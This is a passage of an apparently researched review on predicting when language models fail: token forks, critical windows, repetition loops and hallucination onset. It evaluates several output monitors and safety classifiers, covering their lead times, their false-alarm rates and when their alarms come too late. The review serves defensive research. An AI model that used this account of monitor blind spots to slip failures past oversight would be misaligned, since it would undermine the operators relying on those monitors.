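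Curves based on 30 samples are noisy. If the true share of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so neighboring tokens can seem to differ when they don't. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions, using two models of 8 billion parameters and 200 samples per branch. The noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected if it came from sampling alone. Most of the curves were flat or drifted slowly, with sharp changes at a few forking points. The analysis of the largest forks, where one step changed the final answer in more than a fifth of cases, included only 21 questions. These results suggest that a model is less often one token away from a different answer than it appeared from 30 samples, although some forks remain.

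The greedy text is also only one of many the model could write. In the 2024 study, Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a sampled run would finish without taking a token that greatly changed the likely outcome. That chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task, and was 20% even in the coin-flip task, where no curve had a break. An unlikely token can lead to a different answer without changing the average outcome much, and many small chances add up over a long text. The forks found along one text are therefore a poor guide to when the likely outcome of another run will change.

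### Why a short stretch of text can decide the outcome

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, give a mathematical account of such turns. They call the few steps in which a feature of the output takes shape a critical window. They start from an experiment in which someone cuts off the end of a finished story about a cat and has the model write a new ending. The story will still be about a cat if the cut is small, but it may be about a dog if the cut removes the first mention of the cat.

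The theorem concerns a narrow class of texts inside a wider one, such as cat stories among pet stories. It measures the difference between two sets of texts by the total variation distance, which is 0 if their probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. Suppose the cut satisfies two conditions for some small number $\varepsilon$:

- The beginnings of cat stories and of pet stories in general are still nearly alike, with a distance of at most $\varepsilon$.
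- The beginnings of pet stories and of all other stories are already nearly separate, with a distance of at least $1-\varepsilon^2$.

Then the rewritten stories are distributed almost like pet stories in general. If $W$ is the probability of the other stories divided by that of pet stories, the distance is at most

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $W = 1$, this is 0.085.

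The proof has two steps. First, writing new endings applies the same random process to both sets of beginnings, which can't make them more different than they already were, so rewritten cat stories are within $\varepsilon$ of rewritten pet stories. Second, by Bayes' rule, a model that continues from the beginning of a pet story will rarely leave the subject of pets, because such a beginning almost never occurs in any other kind of story. This accounts for the second term, and adding the two distances gives the bound.

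At such a cut, the text has determined that the story is about a pet but not which pet. The critical window is the stretch of text that determines which pet. The same argument works if we replace cat stories with correct solutions and pet stories with all solutions.

The theorem doesn't require the window to be short. Li and colleagues work out its width for a simplified picture of solving a mathematics problem, in which each step moves one place toward the solution or one place away. A strong solver moves toward it with probability $0.5+\Delta$ and a weak one with probability $0.5-\Delta$. The steps nearly always reveal which solver is at work after

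$$\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon^2)}{2\Delta^2}$$

steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 124 steps if $\Delta$ is 0.2 and 495 if $\Delta$ is 0.1. The number doesn't depend on the length of the solution. In a solution of 100,000 steps, a window of 495 looks like a point, while in one of 600 steps it takes up most of the text. A sudden turn and a gradual one can therefore be the same process on different scales.

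They also looked for windows in the output of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven mathematics and reasoning tests. The windows often coincided with reasoning mistakes, which is consistent with the forks in GPT-3.5's answers. But using the theorem to locate a window requires already knowing how the different kinds of text are distributed. For a real model, finding a window requires cutting and rewriting answers many times.

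### What happens after the first false token

If one token commits a model to an error, the later tokens in that error should be hard to tell from correct ones using the model's own probabilities. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found this pattern in responses from four open models in which annotators had marked every hallucinated passage. The entropy of the next-token probabilities separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, the level of random guessing.

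The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so an entropy-based monitor has one good chance to detect the error and then several poor ones. The software computes the entropy before it draws the token, so it could pause at that point. This would give no earlier warning, however, and the strength of the signal varied greatly between responses.

Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated tokens with sound tokens of every kind, many of which are easy to predict. This is a weakness because the first token of a true name or date is often uncertain too. Many names could follow "born in", for example. A comparison with the first tokens of true names would show how much of the signal comes from error and how much from starting a new piece of information.

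### Loops that need no chance

Random sampling can't explain every failure, because models also turn to undesirable output under greedy decoding, as Huo and Johnson point out. Repetition loops are the clearest example of such a failure. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

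With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it had learned from, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. A model that learned perfectly from another would loop no more often than that model, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the looping to errors in what the smaller models learned.

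They showed how this can happen by training small transformers to walk through a network of points toward a goal. At a junction with five exits, the training examples took the correct exit 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. The model couldn't learn which exit was correct, so it should spread the 70% evenly, giving each exit 14%. Returning to the start would then be the most likely choice at 30%, and greedy decoding would choose it at every visit, so the walk would go in circles. With only two exits, each would get 35%, and greedy decoding would choose one of them instead. In the experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal 5% of the time, while picking an exit at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

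Even small errors can cause failure in a second way. When all five exits were equally good in the training examples, the model still gave some of them slightly higher probabilities, and the same exit usually ranked highest from one visit to the next. With greedy decoding, the model therefore tried the same wrong exits repeatedly and reached the goal in 44% of tests. With some randomness, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

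In real models, the next-token probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins, and each repetition makes the model more certain. So a loop can strengthen gradually, even though greedy decoding makes it inevitable from the start.

The start of a failure can be hard to locate. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B first counted the possible pairings correctly. It then derived the same fact repeatedly in different words, and only later began to repeat a single statement endlessly. The failure could have begun at the first needless derivation or at the first exact repetition. When given the text from just before the final loop, QwQ-32B continued without getting stuck. The outcome therefore depended on what the smaller model had learned as well as on the text.

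### Is a forecast cheaper than running the model?

These patterns allow different forecasts. If the prompt sets the probability of failure and sampling determines the outcome, a monitor can predict the failure rate but not whether a particular answer will fail. After a fork, the outcome of that answer becomes predictable too, which is useful if the model still writes some correct text before the error. A gradual change would give a monitor more time, and the forecast would improve as the text grows.

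Under greedy decoding, a forecast is worth making only if it takes less compute than running the model to the end. The table compares the approaches on a 400-token answer.

| Method | What it provides | Rough cost, in answers written |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt | An estimate of the failure rate | Almost none |
| Tipping formula | Whether the turn is immediate or delayed, and an estimate of n* | Reading the prompt and writing one token |
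| Full greedy run | The whole text, including any failure | 1 |
| Sampling 20 answers | The failure rate for this prompt | 20 |
| Forking analysis, as in 2024 | Where a finished answer was settled | 2,500 |

The last figure follows from the roughly one million tokens that the 2024 method needs for each answer. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues cut this to about an eighth, with a small loss of accuracy, by pooling samples from neighboring positions between forks. That would still be as many tokens as about 300 answers, and pooling did not help at the largest forks. Forking analysis can show researchers how failures arise, but it takes far too much computation to use as a forecast.

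Johnson and Huo's formula passes on cost, but they have hardly tested how well it forecasts the exact moment.

A full run produces the text, but someone still has to recognize the failure in it. A program can detect a loop by counting repetitions, so a trial run is enough to forecast one. For a false sentence such as "She died in Vienna", a trial run produces the sentence but doesn't show that it is false. A method that could reliably flag such errors would be valuable even if it took as much compute as the full run.

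Forecasting a loop is useful only for saving computation, and long outputs leave room for large savings. Pipis and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 30,000 tokens per response. If a response would otherwise loop until that limit, a reliable alarm at the 3,000th token would save 90% of the computation.

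## Do alarms come before the failure or after it?

An alarm partway through a repetition loop still saves computation. But an alarm can prevent a false sentence only if it comes before the first false word, and most studies of monitors don't show whether alarms come that early. They report an AUROC, which measures how well a monitor separates bad responses from good ones but doesn't measure when it raised the alarm.

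### An almost perfect score with no warning

Researchers need one score per response to compute an AUROC for whole responses, so they often use the highest of a monitor's token scores. If the scores on the Curie answer peak at 0.9, the answer's score is 0.9 whether the peak comes before the false "Vienna" or after it.

De Negri and colleagues used repetition loops to show how misleading a high AUROC can be. In their data, every looping response runs to the 4,096-token limit, and few other responses do. They tested a rule that gives a score of 1 to the last token of any response that reaches the limit and 0 to every other token. On Apertus, an open Swiss model with 8 billion parameters, this rule has an AUROC of 0.999. It falls short of 1 only because about 0.2% of healthy responses also reach the limit. Its alarm comes a median of 3,276 tokens after the loop began, when the response has already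 ended.

Accuracy is no better as a measure. Only about 3% of Apertus's responses loop, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right about 97% of the time.

A second demonstration started from a probe with an AUROC of 0.9998. With a threshold that allowed alarms on 1% of healthy responses, the probe's first alarm came before the loop in 24% of cases. De Negri and colleagues then altered the probe's scores in two separate ways that left the AUROC unchanged. Shuffling the scores within each response, which kept the highest score but moved it to a random place, raised the share of early alarms to 96%. Deleting every score except the highest lowered the share to 1%.

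AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing between real probes. The researchers trained probes for Apertus in 27 ways, then ranked them by AUROC on one set of responses and, on another set, by how many of the 256 tokens before each loop they flagged. The two rankings put about two-thirds of all pairs of probes in the same order, compared with half by chance. Ranking by flagged tokens on both sets put 97% of pairs in the same order.

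The same problem occurs in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered the first tests or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

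### The three steps of PREWARN

De Negri and colleagues propose a test called PREWARN, which works for any failure whose onset someone has marked. It has three steps:

1. Set the threshold on a separate group of responses, using a false-alarm budget chosen in advance. With 1,000 healthy responses and a budget of 5%, the threshold is the lowest one at which no more than 50 of them raise an alarm.
2. Run the monitor on new responses with that threshold and record the first token in each response whose score reaches it.
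3. Compare the first alarm with the onset. This gives the share of failing responses that raised any alarm, the share of those alarms that came before the onset, and the median lead.

The first step keeps researchers from choosing a flattering threshold after seeing the results. It also counts false alarms as a user would experience them, because a healthy response counts against the false-alarm budget if even one of its tokens reaches the threshold. For failures such as harmful content, where a miss may do more harm than a false alarm, an operator can set the budget on missed failures instead.

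### Warnings before repetition loops

The researchers applied PREWARN to Apertus, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts at temperature 0.7. The probes read one layer of the model and were trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before each onset. The table gives results at a 5% budget for probes that leave the model unchanged. For comparison, random alarms flag each token with the same small probability, chosen to meet that budget.

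| Model | Loops in the test | First alarm before onset, probe | First alarm before onset, random | Median lead of probe, in tokens | Median position of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 66% | 25% | −172 | 820 |
| Llama | 284 | 59% | 34% | −137 | 1,138 |
| Mistral | 315 | 26% | 17% | +108 | 408 |

The last column follows from how late the token-limit rule is on each model. On Apertus, for example, the rule triggers at the 4,096-token limit, a median of 3,276 tokens after onset, so the median onset is at token 820.

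Both percentage columns count only loops that had an alarm at some point. Nearly every loop had a probe alarm, while about a third had a random one. Random alarms came early in only 6% to 10% of all loops, so the probes' advantage is larger than it looks in the table.

On Apertus and Llama, the probe gives real early warnings. The test is strict because onset is the first token of the loop's first cycle, before any text has repeated, so an alarm during that cycle counts as late. On Mistral, the probe mainly detects loops that have already started. Mistral's loops tend to begin early, which leaves less text in which a warning could come, but the probe's flags also don't become more frequent as a loop approaches.

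The warnings are much less useful for predicting when a loop will begin. The Apertus probe flags 19% of tokens in the 256 tokens before a loop, compared with 6% of earlier tokens. For Llama, the figures are 9% and 3%. A loop is therefore more likely soon after a flag, but an operator can't tell from the flag whether the loop is 20 tokens away or 500.

The stronger type of probe, with trained additions to the model's earlier layers, makes this clearer. On Apertus, the best one flags 58% of the last 256 tokens before a loop, but also 40% of earlier tokens. Its first alarm comes early in 72% of cases, only slightly more often than the simple probe's. It seems to detect early that a response is likely to loop, which is closer to predicting whether a loop will happen than when it will start.

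Simpler rules based on response length, repeated text or the model's confidence gave little warning. At the same budget, none of them gave an early alarm in more than 36% of cases. Repeated text appears only after the loop has completed a cycle, and confidence rises only once the model is copying that cycle.

### Warning or just a long response?

On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended. A probe could therefore raise many early alarms just by tracking the response's length. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this and found that their probes also flag more tokens in healthy responses as those responses get longer.

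Comparing the probes with a simple rule would show how much of their warning comes from length. The rule would raise an alarm at a fixed position, chosen so that only 5% of healthy responses run that far. Since every loop in this data runs to the token limit, the rule would catch all of them, and it would give early warning of any loop that began after that position. The study's only length rule raises its alarm at the token limit, which is too late to be a warning. Its random alarms are a weaker comparison because they don't depend on length. Until someone tests the fixed-position rule, we can't say how much better the probes are.

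On Apertus, the stronger probes flag more of the text long before a loop than they do at any of the first 2,048 positions of healthy responses, so length probably doesn't fully explain these early flags. On Llama, healthy responses reach the same level of flags if they run long enough.

### New sources of prompts

The test prompts above came from the same five sources as the training prompts. De Negri and colleagues also tested on two sources held out of training, competitive programming and medical reasoning. On these, the simple probe's share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, and the median alarm came after the onset. For Apertus it fell to 46%, but that figure is based on only 24 loops.

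The threshold may explain much of this apparent failure to generalize. On the new sources, the probes raised false alarms on about 0.3% of healthy responses instead of 5%, so the old threshold was far stricter than intended. A stricter threshold also reduces early alarms on the original sources. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms there, the shares were 43% for Apertus, 18% for Llama and 8% for Mistral, all slightly lower than on the new sources. The signal may therefore still work on the new sources with a different threshold. An operator could recalibrate using healthy responses from the new source, which are easy to collect, and the results would show whether the signal still works.

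Llama's loops also began much earlier on the new sources, at a median of token 334 instead of 1,138, so there were fewer tokens before the loop in which to raise an alarm.

An average over sources can hide large differences between them. One of the stronger Llama probes raised its first alarm before 95% of the loops in programming responses but only 2% of those in medical responses.

### How many warnings are true

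Because loops are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The Apertus test had about 3,650 responses, ten for each of 365 prompts, and 116 of them looped. The probe's first alarm came early on 76 of the loops (66%). It also raised false alarms on 198 of the roughly 3,534 healthy responses (5.6%, slightly over the budget).

An operator who gets an alarm while the text still looks fine would therefore be right to expect a loop in 76 of 274 cases, or 28%. If $\pi$ is the share of responses that fail, $e$ the share of failures with an early alarm and $f$ the false-alarm rate, this chance is

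$$\frac{\pi e}{\pi e + (1-\pi) f}$$

Llama loops more often, at 7.8% of responses, so its chance is 48% even though its probe warns slightly less often.

These figures are approximate because the researchers left out a few responses they couldn't label, the rates are averages over three trainings of the probe, and rounding changes the counts by a few. The researchers also count a response as healthy if it loops for a while and then stops by itself, so some false alarms may have been right.

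Changing the budget changes the balance between true and false warnings. The same calculation for Apertus gives:

| Budget | Early warnings | Alarms after the onset | False alarms | Median lead, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 65 | 49 | +38 |
| 5% | 76 | 40 | 198 | −172 |
| 10% | 87 | 29 | 378 | −253 |

Going from 1% to 5% adds 27 early warnings and about 150 false alarms. Going from 5% to 10% adds only 11 more early warnings but 180 more false alarms.

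Alarms can come much earlier if an operator accepts more false ones. In a 2026 study of loops in reasoning models, Duan and colleagues reported alarms 1,306 to 1,872 tokens before repetition began, according to a summary by De Negri and colleagues. But the monitors had false-positive rates of 24% to 34%. In the Apertus test, a rate of 24% would mean about 850 false alarms.

### Hallucination as a change point

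PREWARN has so far been applied only to loops. For hallucinations, the closest work measures how quickly an alarm follows the onset. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the theory of change-point detection, which factories use to notice when a machine starts producing faulty parts. A detector receives a stream of measurements whose distribution changes at an unknown time, and it should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

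The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each token, it compares how likely the measurements $X_t$ are in hallucinated text, $p_1$, with how likely they are in accurate text, $p_0$. It adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(X_t)}{p_0(X_t)}\right)$$

If the tokens "She died in Vienna, where she" give log ratios of −1.0, 0.6, −1.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.4, the running total is 0, 0.6, 0, 1.8, 3.9 and 5.3. With a threshold of 4.6, the alarm comes at the second "she", two tokens after the onset. The total resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so a long accurate passage can't build up a large negative total that would delay the alarm.

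Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that there is a limit to how fast any such detector can be. Let $\gamma$ be the average number of accurate tokens between false alarms, and let $D$ be the average log ratio for a hallucinated token, which measures how much evidence each one supplies. For large $\gamma$, the average delay is at least about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

A detector with few false alarms, averaging one every $\gamma$ tokens, needs $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence before it raises an alarm, and it gains $D$ units per token. Itkin estimated $D$ at 3.5 from 33 measurements per token, including text statistics and the model's token probabilities. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is $\ln(100)/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens.

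The value is approximate. Another way of estimating $D$ gives 2.8 and a floor of 1.6 tokens. The calculation also treats the measurements for neighboring tokens as independent, although many overlap, so the true floor is probably higher. A monitor that uses other signals, such as the model's activations, would have a different floor.

Itkin's detectors are much slower than this. On RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the hallucinated passages, the two best versions caught only 24% and 30% of onsets, and took an average of 11.5 and 13.4 tokens to raise an alarm on those. A simpler detector that scored each token separately caught 40% but took 18 tokens. If each miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

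The marked passages last about 11 tokens on average, so an alarm with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens usually comes after the error is over.

Most of the gap between the 11.5-token delay and the floor comes from the detector's score. The best detector extracts about 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5, which alone would raise the delay to 5.9 tokens. Adding measurements of whether repeated samples contradicted the text didn't help, and neither did retraining the detector to give steadier scores on accurate text. Itkin suggests signals from inside the model might do better.

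The low detection rates need careful interpretation because Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. The CUSUM version caught 19% of onsets when the limit was one false alarm per 50 tokens, and 32% when it was one per 200. A stricter limit normally lowers this share, but the rise makes sense if many of the misses were alarms that came too early.

This way of counting follows from the theory, which assumes that text before an onset looks just like text that never fails, so an alarm can only come early by chance. The study therefore shows how quickly a monitor can detect a hallucination, but it doesn't test whether hallucinations have early signs. The results for Apertus and Llama suggest that the assumption is wrong for loops.

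Itkin's false-alarm limit is also much looser than PREWARN's, because it counts tokens instead of responses. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, 70% of accurate 120-token answers would contain at least one, assuming false alarms are independent. Limiting false alarms to 5% of these answers would require a rate of about one per 2,340 tokens, which would raise the floor to 2.2 tokens. The comparison between the two studies is therefore even less favorable to hallucination detectors than it first appears.

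### Why past accuracy gives no warning

Itkin also estimated the hazard of hallucination, which is the chance that the token after an accurate one is hallucinated. It was about 0.44% in the training data. If this hazard applies at every token, a 120-token answer has a 41% chance ($1 - 0.9956^{120}$) of containing at least one hallucination.

In the test data, answers averaged about 126 tokens and 35% of them contained a hallucination. The calculation is somewhat high, partly because the hazard also includes second and later hallucinations in the same answer.

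As with agents, a constant hazard doesn't help predict when the failure will happen. The chance of a hallucination starting in the next 10 tokens is 4.3%, however many accurate tokens came before. A monitor that tracks only whether each earlier token was accurate would therefore raise an alarm either at the first token or only after a hallucination had begun. An early warning has to use other information, such as the wording, the token probabilities or the model's activations.

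The evidence that the hazard is constant is limited. Itkin found that the previous token's label predicts the next label almost as well as the last four labels do. Each additional label improved the fit by less than 0.35%. That comparison doesn't test whether the hazard depends on the question or on the position in the answer. Spataru and colleagues found that false facts tend to come later in biographies written by Llama 2, so position alone could help a monitor predict errors in some kinds of text. Itkin's paper is also a single-author preprint based on one collection of responses.

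### Agents that are going to fail

In 2026, researchers studying agents and harmful output also tried to make alarms come earlier. None of the three studies below measures true lead time, the distance from the alarm to a marked onset.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on records of agents browsing the web, serving customers and working at a command line, among other tasks. Each record was labeled only as a success or a failure. After every step, the monitor estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. With a nominal limit of false alarms on 10% of successful runs, it raised an alarm on 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the set of tasks.

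Two older methods caught 81% to 100% of failed runs on three of the four sets, but like the token-limit rule, they left almost no time to act because their alarms came just before the end. On the study's measure of how early the first alarm came, the older methods scored between 0.03 and 0.12 on average and PrefixGuard between 0.15 and 0.39. Setting the monitor to predict further ahead made its alarms earlier, but it then missed more failures on some tasks.

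As De Negri and colleagues point out, this lead is measured back from the end of the run, because nobody marked where each run first went wrong. In one example, a customer-service agent tried to fix a phone that couldn't send picture messages. The agent kept repeating repairs and never changed the phone's network setting, as the agent had in a successful run. The alarm came at step 13 of 20, seven steps before the final verdict. Acting on it could have saved those steps, but the agent might have already made its decisive mistake.

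Huang and colleagues haven't tested the monitor on new tasks or new agents. De Negri and colleagues found a drop on new prompts, which is a reason to expect weaker results on new tasks and agents, at least until someone recalibrates the threshold.

Calibration can be a problem when there are few runs to learn from. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read models' activations. The monitors reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks, but when false alarms were limited to 5%, they detected only 64% and 72% of the cases they should have. With a 10% limit, they detected 74% and 78%.

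On a third benchmark, which tests web agents, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent runs without the failure were available to set its threshold. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would still trigger no false alarms on 23 such runs 9% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 runs without a false alarm, and ruling out 5% takes 59. Gao therefore set no threshold for this benchmark and concluded that none of the settings tested supported a valid alarm policy.

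Gao also warns against measuring the false alarm rate per step when an agent has many chances to trigger one. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will interrupt 18% of successful 20-step runs.

### Forecasting harmful text

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamGuard, a monitor that tries to forecast harm from the text alone. StreamGuard learns to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a response are, while other monitors learn to recognize when a response has become harmful. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing the sentence would.

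To create the training data, the researchers cut responses off at many points. Four models each wrote four continuations from every point, and another model scored how harmful each completed response was. The average of the 16 scores became the training target. This is close to $q_t$, the chance that a response will turn out bad given its first $t$ tokens, except that the continuations come from other models and each score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

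StreamGuard is designed to warn early, but the test can't show whether it does. On 813 harmful responses, its 8-billion-parameter version raised an alarm "on time" in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. An alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. That includes an alarm ten tokens before the sentence and one on its last word, when the reader may already have seen the harmful instruction.

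Kavumba and colleagues chose this boundary because the annotations mark only sentences, and unsafe sentences often begin with harmless words. In 91% of the responses, the unsafe sentence is the first one, so there is little earlier text in which a warning could come. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor with the same number of parameters that was trained to recognize harm already present, was on time in 89.9% of cases. The small difference suggests that this test mostly measures how quickly a monitor recognizes harm.

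Training StreamGuard on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average raised on-time alarms to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8% on a separate set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. A test of whether forecasting provides real lead time would need responses that stay harmless for several sentences before becoming harmful, with the first harmful token marked, and would have to compare both monitors at the same false-alarm rate.

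## Does trust require knowing the moment of failure?

No monitor yet reliably warns users before an answer goes wrong. How much this matters depends on what trust in a language model requires. In October 2025 Johnson told an audience in Washington that most passengers don't know how a jet flies but trust it because they know someone does. According to the minutes in PSW Science's *AI’s Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point* (2025), he said that not even the people who build language models understand them this way, and that this leads to a lack of trust.

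Johnson and his co-authors have made their case in pieces, across papers, talks and interviews. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who get a run of good output from a model stop checking it.
2. Bad output reads as smoothly as good output, so people who have stopped checking don't notice the turn.
3. Nobody can guard against a turn without knowing when it will come.
4. Therefore, people have good reason to trust a model only if someone can forecast the moment of failure.

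Many people already trust models without any forecast of failure, so the conclusion has to be about good reasons for trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted model output without checking it. In an EY survey, fewer than a third of users verified the output.

### Do people check less after good answers?

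*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how an assistant's past accuracy affects whether people accept its next answer. University students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion and others didn't.

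The table shows how many students switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Feedback after each discussion | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

In the last two rows, the students started with the correct answer and an average confidence of 95%. After four confirmed good answers from the model, the model's output persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer. Restrepo and colleagues see a similar danger in a brief with a sound opening.

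Without feedback, a good record made no clear difference. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in the model starts high and falls when people see it make mistakes, rather than building up through good answers. But their third experiment suggests that trust can also build up. It assigned feedback at random, and among students whose model had been right four times, feedback raised the share who switched from 38% to 67%. Each group had at least 39 students, so the gap is at least 2.7 standard errors. The earlier experiments had little room to show such a rise, because unsure students already switched about 90% of the time without feedback.

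Most people who use a chatbot don't get quick feedback on its answers, so the first premise needs rewording. They may defer to the model from the start, whether or not its earlier answers were good.

The experiments also measured agreement rather than checking, because the students weren't allowed to look anything up. The five questions were separate, whereas the tipping theory is about a change within one text. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that earlier research on reliance hadn't directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use.

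Other evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who reported more trust in the assistant accepted more of its wrong advice. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, but each task had only 20 or 30 participants. The Decoder reports data from Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. The experienced users may have become less careful, or the product may have improved.

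The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment much closer to the first premise. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. But every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall those suggestions caused.

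### Do people notice the turn?

People often miss errors that have no obvious signs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced programs with silent defects. Many missed the defects but were highly confident, because they had run generic checks that couldn't have exposed them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes older research which found that people watching for signals miss a larger share of them as the signals get rarer and the watch gets longer. If a model fails less often, each failure could therefore be harder to catch.

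Knowing the subject helps people judge when to trust a model. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students first discussed a question they had answered confidently. They switched answers 84% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. This difference disappeared on the later questions they were unsure about.

Telling users to distrust everything would protect them from some errors but cause others. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading advice lowered performance from 0.51 to 0.34 on an art task and from 0.51 to 0.44 on a professional dermatology task. On the art task, the people who best resisted bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good, with a correlation of −0.42.

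### Guarding against a failure without a forecast

The third premise is the weakest, because a failure rate can be enough to decide whether to check. If an error has probability $q$ and costs $L$ when it slips through, and a check that would catch it costs $c$, checking pays when

$$qL > c$$

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this rule on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against company accounts. Looking up a line took 3 minutes, and a missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts contained an error. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in almost every draft, and switched between the two near that threshold. It needed no information about where an error would be.

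People may not use a rate as well as this. In the first row of the table, 61% of students still sided with the model on the fifth question after seeing it get the first four wrong.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how well a system separates its good answers from its bad ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other needed them to review 39.2%, about a third more.

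### What the law means by foreseeable

In March 2026 Restrepo and colleagues based a legal argument on the tipping theory. Lawyers who filed invented cases had told courts that they didn't know an AI system could fabricate them. Restrepo and colleagues argue that if a formula can calculate the step at which fabrication begins, fabrication is a "foreseeable engineering risk" and this excuse fails. Nicholas Restrepo, one of the four authors, lists his affiliation as d-AI-ta Consulting, a firm that may have a commercial interest in how lawyers manage AI risk.

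Legal foreseeability doesn't usually require predicting when harm will occur. In negligence law, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that general kind. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a US case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is at fault for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident times the loss the accident would cause. This is the same comparison as $qL > c$. It requires a probability, which a failure rate supplies, but not the time of the accident.

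Under product liability, by contrast, a manufacturer can be liable for a badly made item even if it took every care. But when a claim concerns a product's design or warnings, many US courts ask whether the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design or a better warning. Evidence that a chatbot invents citations in 2% of briefs would make the risk foreseeable, even without a formula for predicting when it will happen.

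Restrepo and colleagues concede much of this. They write that courts don't need the tipping theory to punish lawyers for unverified citations, because existing duties are enough. They also acknowledge that ethics guidance issued since 2024, including an opinion from the American Bar Association, had already made it harder for lawyers to plead ignorance.

The announcement of Johnson's 2025 lecture went further, calling AI failure "a foreseeable—and thus legally liable—product defect". Liability doesn't follow from foreseeability, because a person who sues over a product still has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the loss. The legal paper is more careful and says that courts have no settled doctrine for AI research tools. Its nearest example is *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court in 2025 allowed claims about an algorithm's design to proceed.

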